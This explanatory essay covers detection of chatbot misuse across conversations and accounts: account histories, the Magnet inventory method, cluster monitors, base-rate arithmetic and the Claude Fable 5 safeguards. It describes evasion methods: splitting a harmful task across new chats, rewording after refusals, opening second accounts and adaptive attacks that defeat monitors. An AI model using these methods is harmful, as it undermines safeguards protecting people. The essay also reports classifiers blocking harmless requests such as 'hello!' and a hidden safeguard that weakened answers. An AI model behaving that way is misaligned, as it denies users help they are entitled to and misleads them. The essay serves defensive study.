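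Harmless users can learn from this that a new chat fixes an unreasonable refusal, so opening one is poor evidence of an attack. New chats also help attackers. *Magnet* tested nine models by giving them the parts of a harmful task in three ways. An attack counted as successful if it produced at least half of what the task required. Attacks succeeded in 18.7% of runs when a single message contained all the parts, in 26% when the parts came one after another in the same conversation, and in 37.4% when each part had its own conversation. Two of the models showed no meaningful increase.

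### Keeping a history for each account

The idea of checking a user's earlier requests comes from the protection of image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Someone who wants such a program to mislabel a photograph can send it many slightly altered copies and use the replies to guide the next change. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed storing a compressed version of every image an account had recently sent. For each new image $x$, their system finds the $k$ most similar stored images, $x_1,\dots,x_k$, and computes the average distance

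$$\bar d(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert E(x)-E(x_i)\rVert,$$

where $E$ is the compressed version. If the average is too small, the system flags the account. The researchers set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary images. Compression saves space, and it also reduces the privacy risk of keeping what users upload.

Loosening such a threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the share of attacks that such systems can detect.

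The compromise is worse for text than for images. Sabolić and colleagues point out that only attackers sent image classifiers many similar queries, whereas harmless chatbot users often send similar requests. Similarity alone could therefore reveal an attack on an image classifier, but a chatbot company also has to judge whether a group of similar requests is harmful.

Text is also easier to vary than images. An altered photograph still has to look like the original, which limits how far an attacker can change it, but Carl can reword his question about Dana Reyes without that limit. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an attack designed to evade image detectors got past a new one only by adding so much visual noise that the result was useless.

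Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, applied the idea of an account history to language models. They wrote 50 biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weaker models couldn't answer, then used a program to split each question into harmless-looking ones. The harmless requests used for comparison came from biology questions that the safety-trained models almost never refused, so they were close in subject to the attacks.

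One detector gives each request a suspicion score and keeps the 30 highest-scoring requests from the account's whole history. A language model then labels the account harmful or harmless based on those 30 requests. Keeping the most suspicious requests works better than keeping the most recent ones, because newer harmless requests soon push suspicious ones off a list of recent requests.

Judging accounts instead of single requests raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a version of Llama Guard trained on the same kind of attack. An account's history helped more when the judge was a larger model that could make sense of 30 requests at once.

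Even so, only 13% to 19% of the alarms were correct when the threshold was set to catch 90% of attacks. That share hardly depended on how rare the harmful requests were in an attacker's history. When the detector judged requests one at a time, 16% of its alarms were correct if one request in ten was harmful, but almost none were if one in 4,000 was. Looking at an account's history evidently helps detect evidence that would otherwise get lost among ordinary requests, but a company couldn't ban people based on these alarms.

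### Tracking what the user has obtained

Both of those systems judge what users send. *Magnet* instead proposes recording what the model has given them, on the grounds that users can easily disguise their purpose but still need the pieces of information to achieve it. This record resembles the disclosure score in *Stateful Guardrails*, except that it carries over from one conversation to the next.

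Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every conversation, a language model reads only the chatbot's replies and marks each component 1 if the replies supplied it and 0 if they didn't. The account's inventory $V$ combines the marks from all its conversations,

$$V=v_1\lor v_2\lor\dots\lor v_n,$$

where $\lor$ means "or", so a component counts once it has appeared in any conversation. The system flags the account when the inventory contains a chosen fraction of the components for any attack on the list.

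Suppose an expert has listed three components for locating a private person: neighbourhood, street and house number. Carl learns the neighbourhood in one chat (1, 0, 0), gets a recipe in another (0, 0, 0), learns the street in a third (0, 1, 0) and asks about the neighbourhood again in a fourth (1, 0, 0). The recipe and the repeated question don't change his inventory, which is (1, 1, 0). If the threshold is two thirds, the system flags him before he gets the house number.

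The researchers compared this method with two others on 336 scenarios. One alternative judged each conversation separately, and the other gave a language model the 20 most suspicious messages from the user's history.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 0.61 |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 0.82 |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% | 0.84 |

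The large improvement came from looking across conversations at all. These percentages fit a test with 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios, in which Magnet would have caught 126 attacks and the 20-message detector 121. That difference of five attacks could easily be due to chance.

Magnet had a clearer advantage when the history was repetitive. The researchers copied one conversation's messages up to 25 times. The copies displaced other evidence in the 20-message detector, whose recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's stayed between 62% and 73%.

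Magnet doesn't detect persistent probing that fails. If Carl asks for the address six times and the model refuses every time, his inventory is empty. The test even included unsuccessful attacks among its harmless scenarios. This protects Ruth, whose repeated questions don't count against her, but it also means that the system can't warn a company about someone who hasn't yet succeeded. To get that warning, a company would have to combine Magnet with a count of refused attempts. The paper similarly recommends keeping evidence about intent and evidence about output as separate signals.

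Magnet also depends on its list, so if no expert has thought to include locating a private person, Carl can collect all three facts unnoticed. It can raise a false alarm when honest work requires the same components as an attack. For example, a company's web developer may need both a login page and an email asking customers to reset their passwords, which are also the main parts of a scam. The researchers tested only two kinds of attack, so it isn't clear how often such overlaps would cause false alarms in other fields.

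### Second accounts

An account history is useful only if the attacker keeps the same account, and *Magnet* assumes they do. Chen and colleagues expected attackers to open new accounts, so they judged their defence by how many accounts an attack used up. If every account requires a phone number or a credit card, the attacker needs another one after each detection.

That cost deters some people more than others. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) accuses three rival AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange over 16 million messages with Claude, or roughly 670 per account, in order to copy its abilities. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The developers wanted training data rather than refused content, but they had much the same reason to spread their requests. Individual prompts could look harmless, and the pattern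 became clear only when thousands of similar ones arrived from coordinated accounts.

A single person can also get past a ban. In June 2025, OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of someone who later carried out an attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, told the Canadian government that this person had used a second account. OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who return, but the company discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

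Companies can look for links between accounts, as Anthropic did using internet addresses, shared payment methods and matching patterns of activity. According to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), OpenAI began in early November to limit how many paid accounts could use the same device or payment card. But people in one household may share both, and a mistaken link attaches one person's record to another. 凤凰网科技's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026) describes a paying ChatGPT user whose account OpenAI closed for a supposed connection to a banned one. The user said that OpenAI rejected an appeal in about an hour. The user also denied ever having another account, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the two accounts were connected.

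### Grouping requests from all users

The cluster monitor that Brown and colleagues published in 2026 avoids the question of who owns which account. It looks for related requests from anyone, and handles each new request as follows:

1. A language model reads the request with the conversation around it and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model computes the embedding of the same text, $e$.
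3. The system compares $e$ with the centre of each existing group, $c_j$, and picks the group for which the similarity $e\cdot c_j$ is highest. If even that similarity is too low, the request starts a new group. Otherwise it joins the group, and the system adjusts the group's centre.
4. The system stores the request and its score in the group's record, leaving out duplicates.
5. It calls on a second judge in two situations. Either the request is suspicious on its own, though not enough to refuse outright, or the group has accumulated enough suspicious requests from other conversations.
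6. The second judge, also a language model, reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier ones in its group, then allows or refuses it.

The system therefore checks how suspicious a group's requests are, as well as how many there are. It adds up the group's $k$ highest scores and brings in the second judge if the total exceeds a threshold. For illustration, suppose that $k$ is 4 and the threshold is 1.6. Four requests with scores of 0.5 total 2.0, which is enough to bring in the second judge, although none of them would have caused alarm alone. Ten thousand requests for cover letters, each with a score of 0.01, contribute only 0.04 because only the four highest scores count.

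Comparing a request with group centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier request. About 99% of requests took little longer than with an ordinary monitor, because the second judge never read them.

Grouping may work better for requests repeated in new chats than for follow-ups within one chat. In the original conversation, Carl could write "Just the street, then" without naming Dana Reyes. In a new chat, he has to give the name again, and the system can match it. However, the system could also group Ruth's question about serving papers on Dana Reyes with Carl's requests, and the second judge would then read them together.

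To test the monitor, the researchers built an attack in which one model split a cybersecurity exercise across separate conversations, none of which contained the whole aim. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. The researchers hid 50 of the new attacks among harmless records of coding and web tasks, and repeated the test five times with different harmless records. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate was the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused a request.

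| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Cluster | 81.1–87.2% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Cluster | 65.8% | 1.5% |
| 100, stricter settings | Standard | 85.0% | 9.0% |
| 100, stricter settings | Cluster | 85.0% | 4.3% |

The cluster monitor was better in every comparison and caught attacks about 30% earlier. But when harmless traffic became ten times as common, it either caught fewer attacks at a comparable false-positive rate or raised more false alarms to catch as many. Real services have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack. The harmless records also came mostly from routine tasks, so they probably included few people asking again after a refusal.

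Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, with full access to its scores and groups. They sent more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user names. Changes in vocabulary could spread one attack across neighbouring groups, so the researchers made the monitor check several related groups at once. Ambiguous requests also stayed in a group's record for too long and caused false alarms. The final version therefore passes only the most suspicious entries to the second judge.

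The researchers designed the monitor to catch tasks divided into parts, but it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because testers reused versions of the same attempt in new conversations and under new names. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across conversations. Within a single conversation, the rate rose at first and then levelled off.

Part of this difference may come from the second judge's instructions, which treat repetition within one conversation as weaker evidence than a pattern across several. That rule makes sense for attacks split across conversations, but when many people ask about the same news story, such as the Danish politician's arrest, a monitor using it could mistake them for a coordinated group.

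In November 2026, Sabolić and colleagues found that this kind of grouping cut one automated attack's success rate from 80% to 9%, but that attacks adapted to the defence succeeded up to 100% of the time.

### Users who leave for another model

Even a monitor that covers all of one company's accounts misses requests made to other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company increasingly finds attackers who seem to use several AI models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes an attacker whom both OpenAI and Anthropic had caught. Each company had presumably recorded only part of what the attacker did.

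Some of the activity may not reach any company. One attacker in the Talos logs moved to an uncensored model after failing to get the first model to comply. The attackers in the 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues used a weaker model that anyone can download to divide the task and assemble the answers. The company that ran the stronger model received only the individual questions, which looked harmless.

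Some harmless users also leave after a refusal. One person interviewed by Tang and colleagues switched to Gemini, and Kireyev found that refusals often made users less likely to write again. Neither study shows how many people got help elsewhere. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* leaves the effect of refusals on people's later behaviour to future research.

If Ruth and Carl both leave after one refusal, their records at the first company are identical, and Carl's count of refused attempts starts again at zero at the next company. A company that introduces a detector and then records fewer repeated requests can't tell whether it has deterred attackers, driven away people with ordinary needs, or moved both to a competitor.

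Companies could share information about these attempts. Anthropic already gives other AI developers and cloud providers technical information that helps them recognise the networks of fraudulent accounts. Sharing individual users' refused requests would be far more intrusive. If Ruth switched to another company's chatbot, that company might learn that she had tried to get a former colleague's home address, but not that she had court papers to deliver.

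## False alarms, base rates and how to respond to suspicion

A detector with a longer memory raises more alarms for a company to act on. Whether the company should respond with a question, a warning or a ban depends on how likely an alarm is to be right, which depends on how rare extraction attempts are.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000,000 conversations are extraction attempts, since outsiders have no good measurement of the real rate. Suppose also that the detector has 78% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, which are the figures for Claude's self-assessment if we treat its agreement with a stronger model as accuracy.

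The detector flags 78 of the 100 attempts. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, or 1%. Only 78 of the 10,077 flags, or 0.8%, are correct.

With base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{br}{br+(1-b)f}.$$

The next table keeps the same detector and changes only the assumed base rate.

| Attempts per million conversations | Attempts flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
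|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |
| 100 | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 780 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 7,800 | 9,900 | 44% |

A company could raise the base rate by running the detector only on conversations in which the model refuses and the user tries again. Suppose 10,000 of the million conversations fit that description, including all 100 attempts. With the same error rates, the detector would raise 99 false alarms, and 44% of its flags would be right. But the harmless users in this group look the most like attackers. If the detector flagged 20% of them, it would raise 1,980 false alarms, and under 4% of its flags would be right. Either result is possible, since the real false-alarm rate for these users is unknown.

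Checking every flag a second time removes most false alarms if the second check's mistakes are unrelated to the first's. With 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the second check would confirm about 70 of the 78 attempts and 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. About 41% of the remaining flags would be right, but the second check would miss about eight attempts that the first had caught.

Real checks are rarely independent in this way. The second usually uses the same transcript as the first and may have been trained on the same labels, so the two will often make the same mistakes. If the second check confirmed 30% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 3,000 harmless conversations would still be flagged, and only 2.3% of the flags would be correct. A better second check uses evidence that the first one didn't have, such as the document listing what a security tester may attack, or the user's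 reaction to the offer of a process server.

Long conversations create more false alarms too. If a detector checks every turn and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 turns is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{50}\approx 4.9\%.$$

In practice the errors aren't independent, because a phrase that triggers the detector at turn 5 is still in the conversation at turn 6. Fewer than 4.9% of conversations would have a false alarm, but some users would get several in a row.

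### The Claude Fable 5 safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers deliberately set to block some harmless requests. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's replies. When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

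Anthropic explained that Fable 5 could give attackers help they couldn't find elsewhere, and that the same question might come from someone defending a computer system or someone attacking it. It expected attackers to keep trying to get past the safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls the extra blocking of probably harmless requests a "safety margin". Many jailbreaks move the boundary only slightly, so a user who gets just past it reaches material that was probably harmless. The margin is a sensible defence against persistent probing because it makes the first successful rewording less useful to an attacker.

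Anthropic blocked almost everything in biology when it launched Fable 5. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

Users soon found blocks that were hard to defend. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) describes a bug report from Mike Famulare, a disease researcher at the Gates Foundation, which said that the classifier in Anthropic's coding tool switched models on the first turn of nearly every session, including one where the only input was "hello!" An immunologist complained that the word "cancer" triggered a block, and another user couldn't get help with a security architect's résumé. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever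 seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" also led to a downgrade, though it got a normal answer soon afterwards.

Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief called this a false-positive rate of roughly 5%, and reported far more false alarms in tests with legitimate security prompts. Anthropic's figure counts every session in which a classifier intervened, rightly or wrongly, so it would be close to the false-positive rate if attacks are rare. The average doesn't show how much the frequency of blocks varies between users. Famulare saw them constantly, though someone writing a novel might never see one.

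Some of the blocks were deliberate rather than classifier errors. Anthropic lists debugging and questions about historical software flaws as benign uses that it doesn't intend to block, but it does block a large fraction of the low-risk work that could serve either attackers or defenders. A company might leave these blocks out of its false-positive rate, even though they deny harmless users help just as classifier errors do.

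The first major revision made the filters stricter. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic noted that the technique had produced only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, so the stricter filters added little direct protection in this case despite causing more false alarms.

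In August, Anthropic relaxed the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Users could then get help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

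The reduction suggests that most of the original biology blocks were unnecessary. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests, but its announcement doesn't give the miss rate for either version, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

### How blocking creates more suspects

A user whose harmless request triggers a block has an obvious next step, and Anthropic recommends it. The advice in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* is that editing the previous message before retrying often helps. If a separate detector treats retries as suspicious, the two systems can form a loop:

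1. The filter blocks a harmless request.
2. The user changes the wording and tries again.
3. The detector counts the new message as another attempt to get refused content.
4. The higher count makes another block more likely, and the user rewords the request again.

A stricter filter makes retries weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1% of a million conversations, and half of those users edit and retry, which makes 5,000 harmless retriers. If all 100 attackers also retry, about 2% of the retriers are attackers. If a stricter filter wrongly blocks 5%, there are 25,000 harmless retriers, and the share of attackers falls to about 0.4%. The attackers' behavior hasn't changed, but a company that sees nearly five times as many retries might think it is under attack.

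Users can also have trouble finding what to change, because Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and the model's memory of earlier conversations. If the text that triggered the classifier is in one of these sources, a user may reword a harmless question several times without fixing the problem. In the log, this would look much like someone searching for a wording that gets past the classifier.

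Retrying can also cost money. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before the model writes anything. It chose these categories because their false-positive rates were the lowest as of September 2026. The charge discourages attackers from using a program to send thousands of variations, but harmless users who trigger one of these classifiers pay it too.

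Switching to a weaker model can interrupt the loop, because a user who gets a good answer from Opus has no reason to reword the question. But if the user switches back to Fable 5 while the original request is still in the conversation, the same text may trigger another block. Anthropic doesn't say in its advice whether retries count against an account. A company that does count them should at least exclude from the count any block it later recognises as a mistake and the retries that followed.

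### Matching the response to the doubt

A response that would be unfair to someone who is probably innocent may be reasonable if the evidence is strong or the possible harm is severe. Let $p$ be the probability that a flag is right, $B$ the harm that a response prevents when it is right, and $C$ the harm that it does to an innocent user when it is wrong. The response does more good than harm if

$$pB>(1-p)C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{B}{C}>\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

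With one detector and the assumed base rate, $B$ has to be more than 128 times $C$, but an independent second check lowers that to about 1.4 times. This comparison is the best argument for Anthropic's caution about biological weapons, where $B$ could be enormous and $C$ is usually an answer from a weaker model. Blocking "hello!" is still unjustified because it prevents no harm.

The table compares six responses in the case of Ruth and Carl.

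| Response | Harm to Ruth if the suspicion is wrong | Effect on Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | An extra message, and perhaps a private detail | He can make up an answer |
| Safe partial answer | Less help than she asked for | He doesn't get the address |
| Weaker model | Lower-quality help for the rest of the conversation | Little, if the weaker model can also find the address |
| Stricter threshold | More blocks, possibly on unrelated questions | Fewer of his rewordings work |
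| Human review | A stranger reads about her lawsuit | He may have the address before anyone looks |
| Suspension | Loss of her account and any work that depends on it | He may open another account |

Asking Ruth what she means does the least harm, provided the chatbot doesn't demand that she prove her innocence. Several people Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted chatbots to ask such clarifying questions. The evidence that this would work is indirect, because the simulated users in CarryOnBench volunteered their clarifications, and real users may not answer when a chatbot asks.

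The case for a safe partial answer is stronger. People in the survey by Zheng, Hu and colleagues preferred one to a flat refusal, and Claude Haiku 4.5's results in CarryOnBench suggest that a model can give one with little extra harm. OpenAI takes a similar approach to violence. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), ChatGPT should discuss the subject for educational or historical reasons but may omit operational details.

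Switching to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from the stronger model's abilities. Opus may be unable to provide the most dangerous help with hacking, but a former colleague's address is no safer coming from Opus than from Fable. The harm to innocent users also depends on what they need. Someone asking about a lab result may not notice the difference, but a specialist may need exactly the ability that the company withholds. In a newsletter, a Talos security researcher argues from experience that refusals can slow or halt a company's investigation of an attack, giving the attacker more time, but does not measure how often this happens.

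Applying a stricter threshold to users who have already triggered an alarm risks the loop described above. If it raises the false-alarm rate per turn from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm over 50 turns rises from 4.9% to 39%. Users then need a way to restore the normal threshold, as in OpenAI's approach to age. Better Internet for Kids' *About our SID activities* includes the company's statement that ChatGPT will default to its under-18 settings when a user's age is uncertain, and that adults will have ways to verify theirs. Proving a harmless purpose is harder than proving an age. Anthropic lets security professionals apply for verification on its Opus models, but an ordinary person with one awkward question is unlikely to apply.

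Human review can correct a detector's mistakes before they affect anyone. OpenAI's reviewers read the surrounding conversation, look for patterns over time, and can dismiss a flag. But at five minutes each, reviewing the 10,077 flags in the example would take about 840 hours and find 78 attempts. The independent second check would cut the review time to about 14 hours. Reviewers also need better evidence than the detector had, or they may repeat its mistakes.

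Suspension does the most damage, so a company should require the most evidence for it. In the example, banning everyone flagged would remove the users behind 128 harmless conversations for each real attempt. OpenAI often sends a warning first. According to OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*, users may be warned for trying to circumvent safety filters, further violations may lead to deactivation, and users can appeal.

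Even a warning can hurt, particularly when it implies a serious crime. FranklyAnnoying (2025) called the automated email "very insulting" in *False Child exploitation policy violation warning from OpenAI?!*, an OpenAI forum discussion of supposedly false warnings about child exploitation. One complaint can't show how often such warnings are wrong, but it is a reason for warnings to describe the activity without accusing the user of a motive.

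### Whether to tell users

Another Fable 5 safeguard was originally hidden from users. It made replies less effective if a request appeared to concern the development of advanced language models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that AI researchers and former Anthropic employees objected within hours. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible.

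In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company explained that it had kept the safeguard secret because attackers can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. When Anthropic made the change, it warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. A notice can therefore help users whose requests are wrongly blocked, but it can also increase their number.

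Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters, even frustrating ones. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he objected to making a model less capable without the user's knowledge, because he could no longer trust it for his own work. A researcher who doesn't know that an answer was weakened may waste days on it and can't report the false alarm.

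How much a notice helps an attacker depends on what the attacker wants. Carl can see that a reply contains no address, so he learns little from a notice. Someone seeking a complicated piece of code might not realise that the system had weakened it, so leaving out the notice would hinder them more. But honest programmers would have the same difficulty judging the code. For most requests, telling users that a safeguard has restricted an answer probably helps harmless people more than attackers.

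The argument for detailed explanations is weaker. If the notice identified the phrase or score that triggered a block, an attacker could use it to guide the next attempt. In Anthropic's self-assessment tests, even knowing that a block had occurred helped attackers. A company can state the general reason and offer a way to report a mistake without revealing how close the user came to the threshold. It can also investigate a suspicious account without telling the user, as long as it notifies them before restricting the account and allows an appeal.

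### The privacy cost of a longer memory

To recognise Carl when he returns in a new conversation, a company has to store some record of his earlier ones. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, a pattern that no single request reveals. Stolen accounts are another example, since a single request may look normal even when the account's overall activity doesn't.

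For this reason, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data storage with Fable 5, even for business customers who had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. It promised not to train models on this data. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in cases such as an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless it has flagged the conversation or is legally required to keep the data.

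The exception for flagged conversations makes false alarms a privacy problem too. If the company in the example kept all 10,077 flagged conversations for longer, it would be keeping 9,999 harmless ones. Unusually many of those would probably be about illness, crime and disputes, because people ask sensitive questions about those subjects for harmless reasons.

Some organisations couldn't accept the storage requirement. Banks, hospitals and law firms have rules about who may see their clients' information. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some independent testers also withheld their private test questions, which made the model harder to evaluate. In September 2026, after consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and Anthropic's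 software looks for patterns of misuse and sends any flags to the customer's staff. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy the month before.

Anthropic's 30-day minimum for data retention still applies to most customers, although Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes the change as a retreat from that rule. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models up to Fable 5.2 from November 2026, keeps the minimum as the default. Eligible organisations can use the models without storage while they wait for the new system. Filters still check their requests on arrival, but patterns that emerge over several days are harder to detect without a stored record.

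The alternative is for businesses, so individuals don't have the same choice. Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans before the new rule. The alternative also leaves a privacy problem. If Ruth uses Claude through her employer, a colleague may read her flagged conversation instead of a stranger at Anthropic, and she might mind that more.

A company could store less, such as the refused request and a count of retries, and delete the record after a month. It would probably still detect a program sending hundreds of variations within that time, though Carl could wait until the record expired. Storing less protects Ruth's privacy, but it could also be unfair to her, because the record might include her three requests for an address and omit her message about court papers, which is evidence in her favour.
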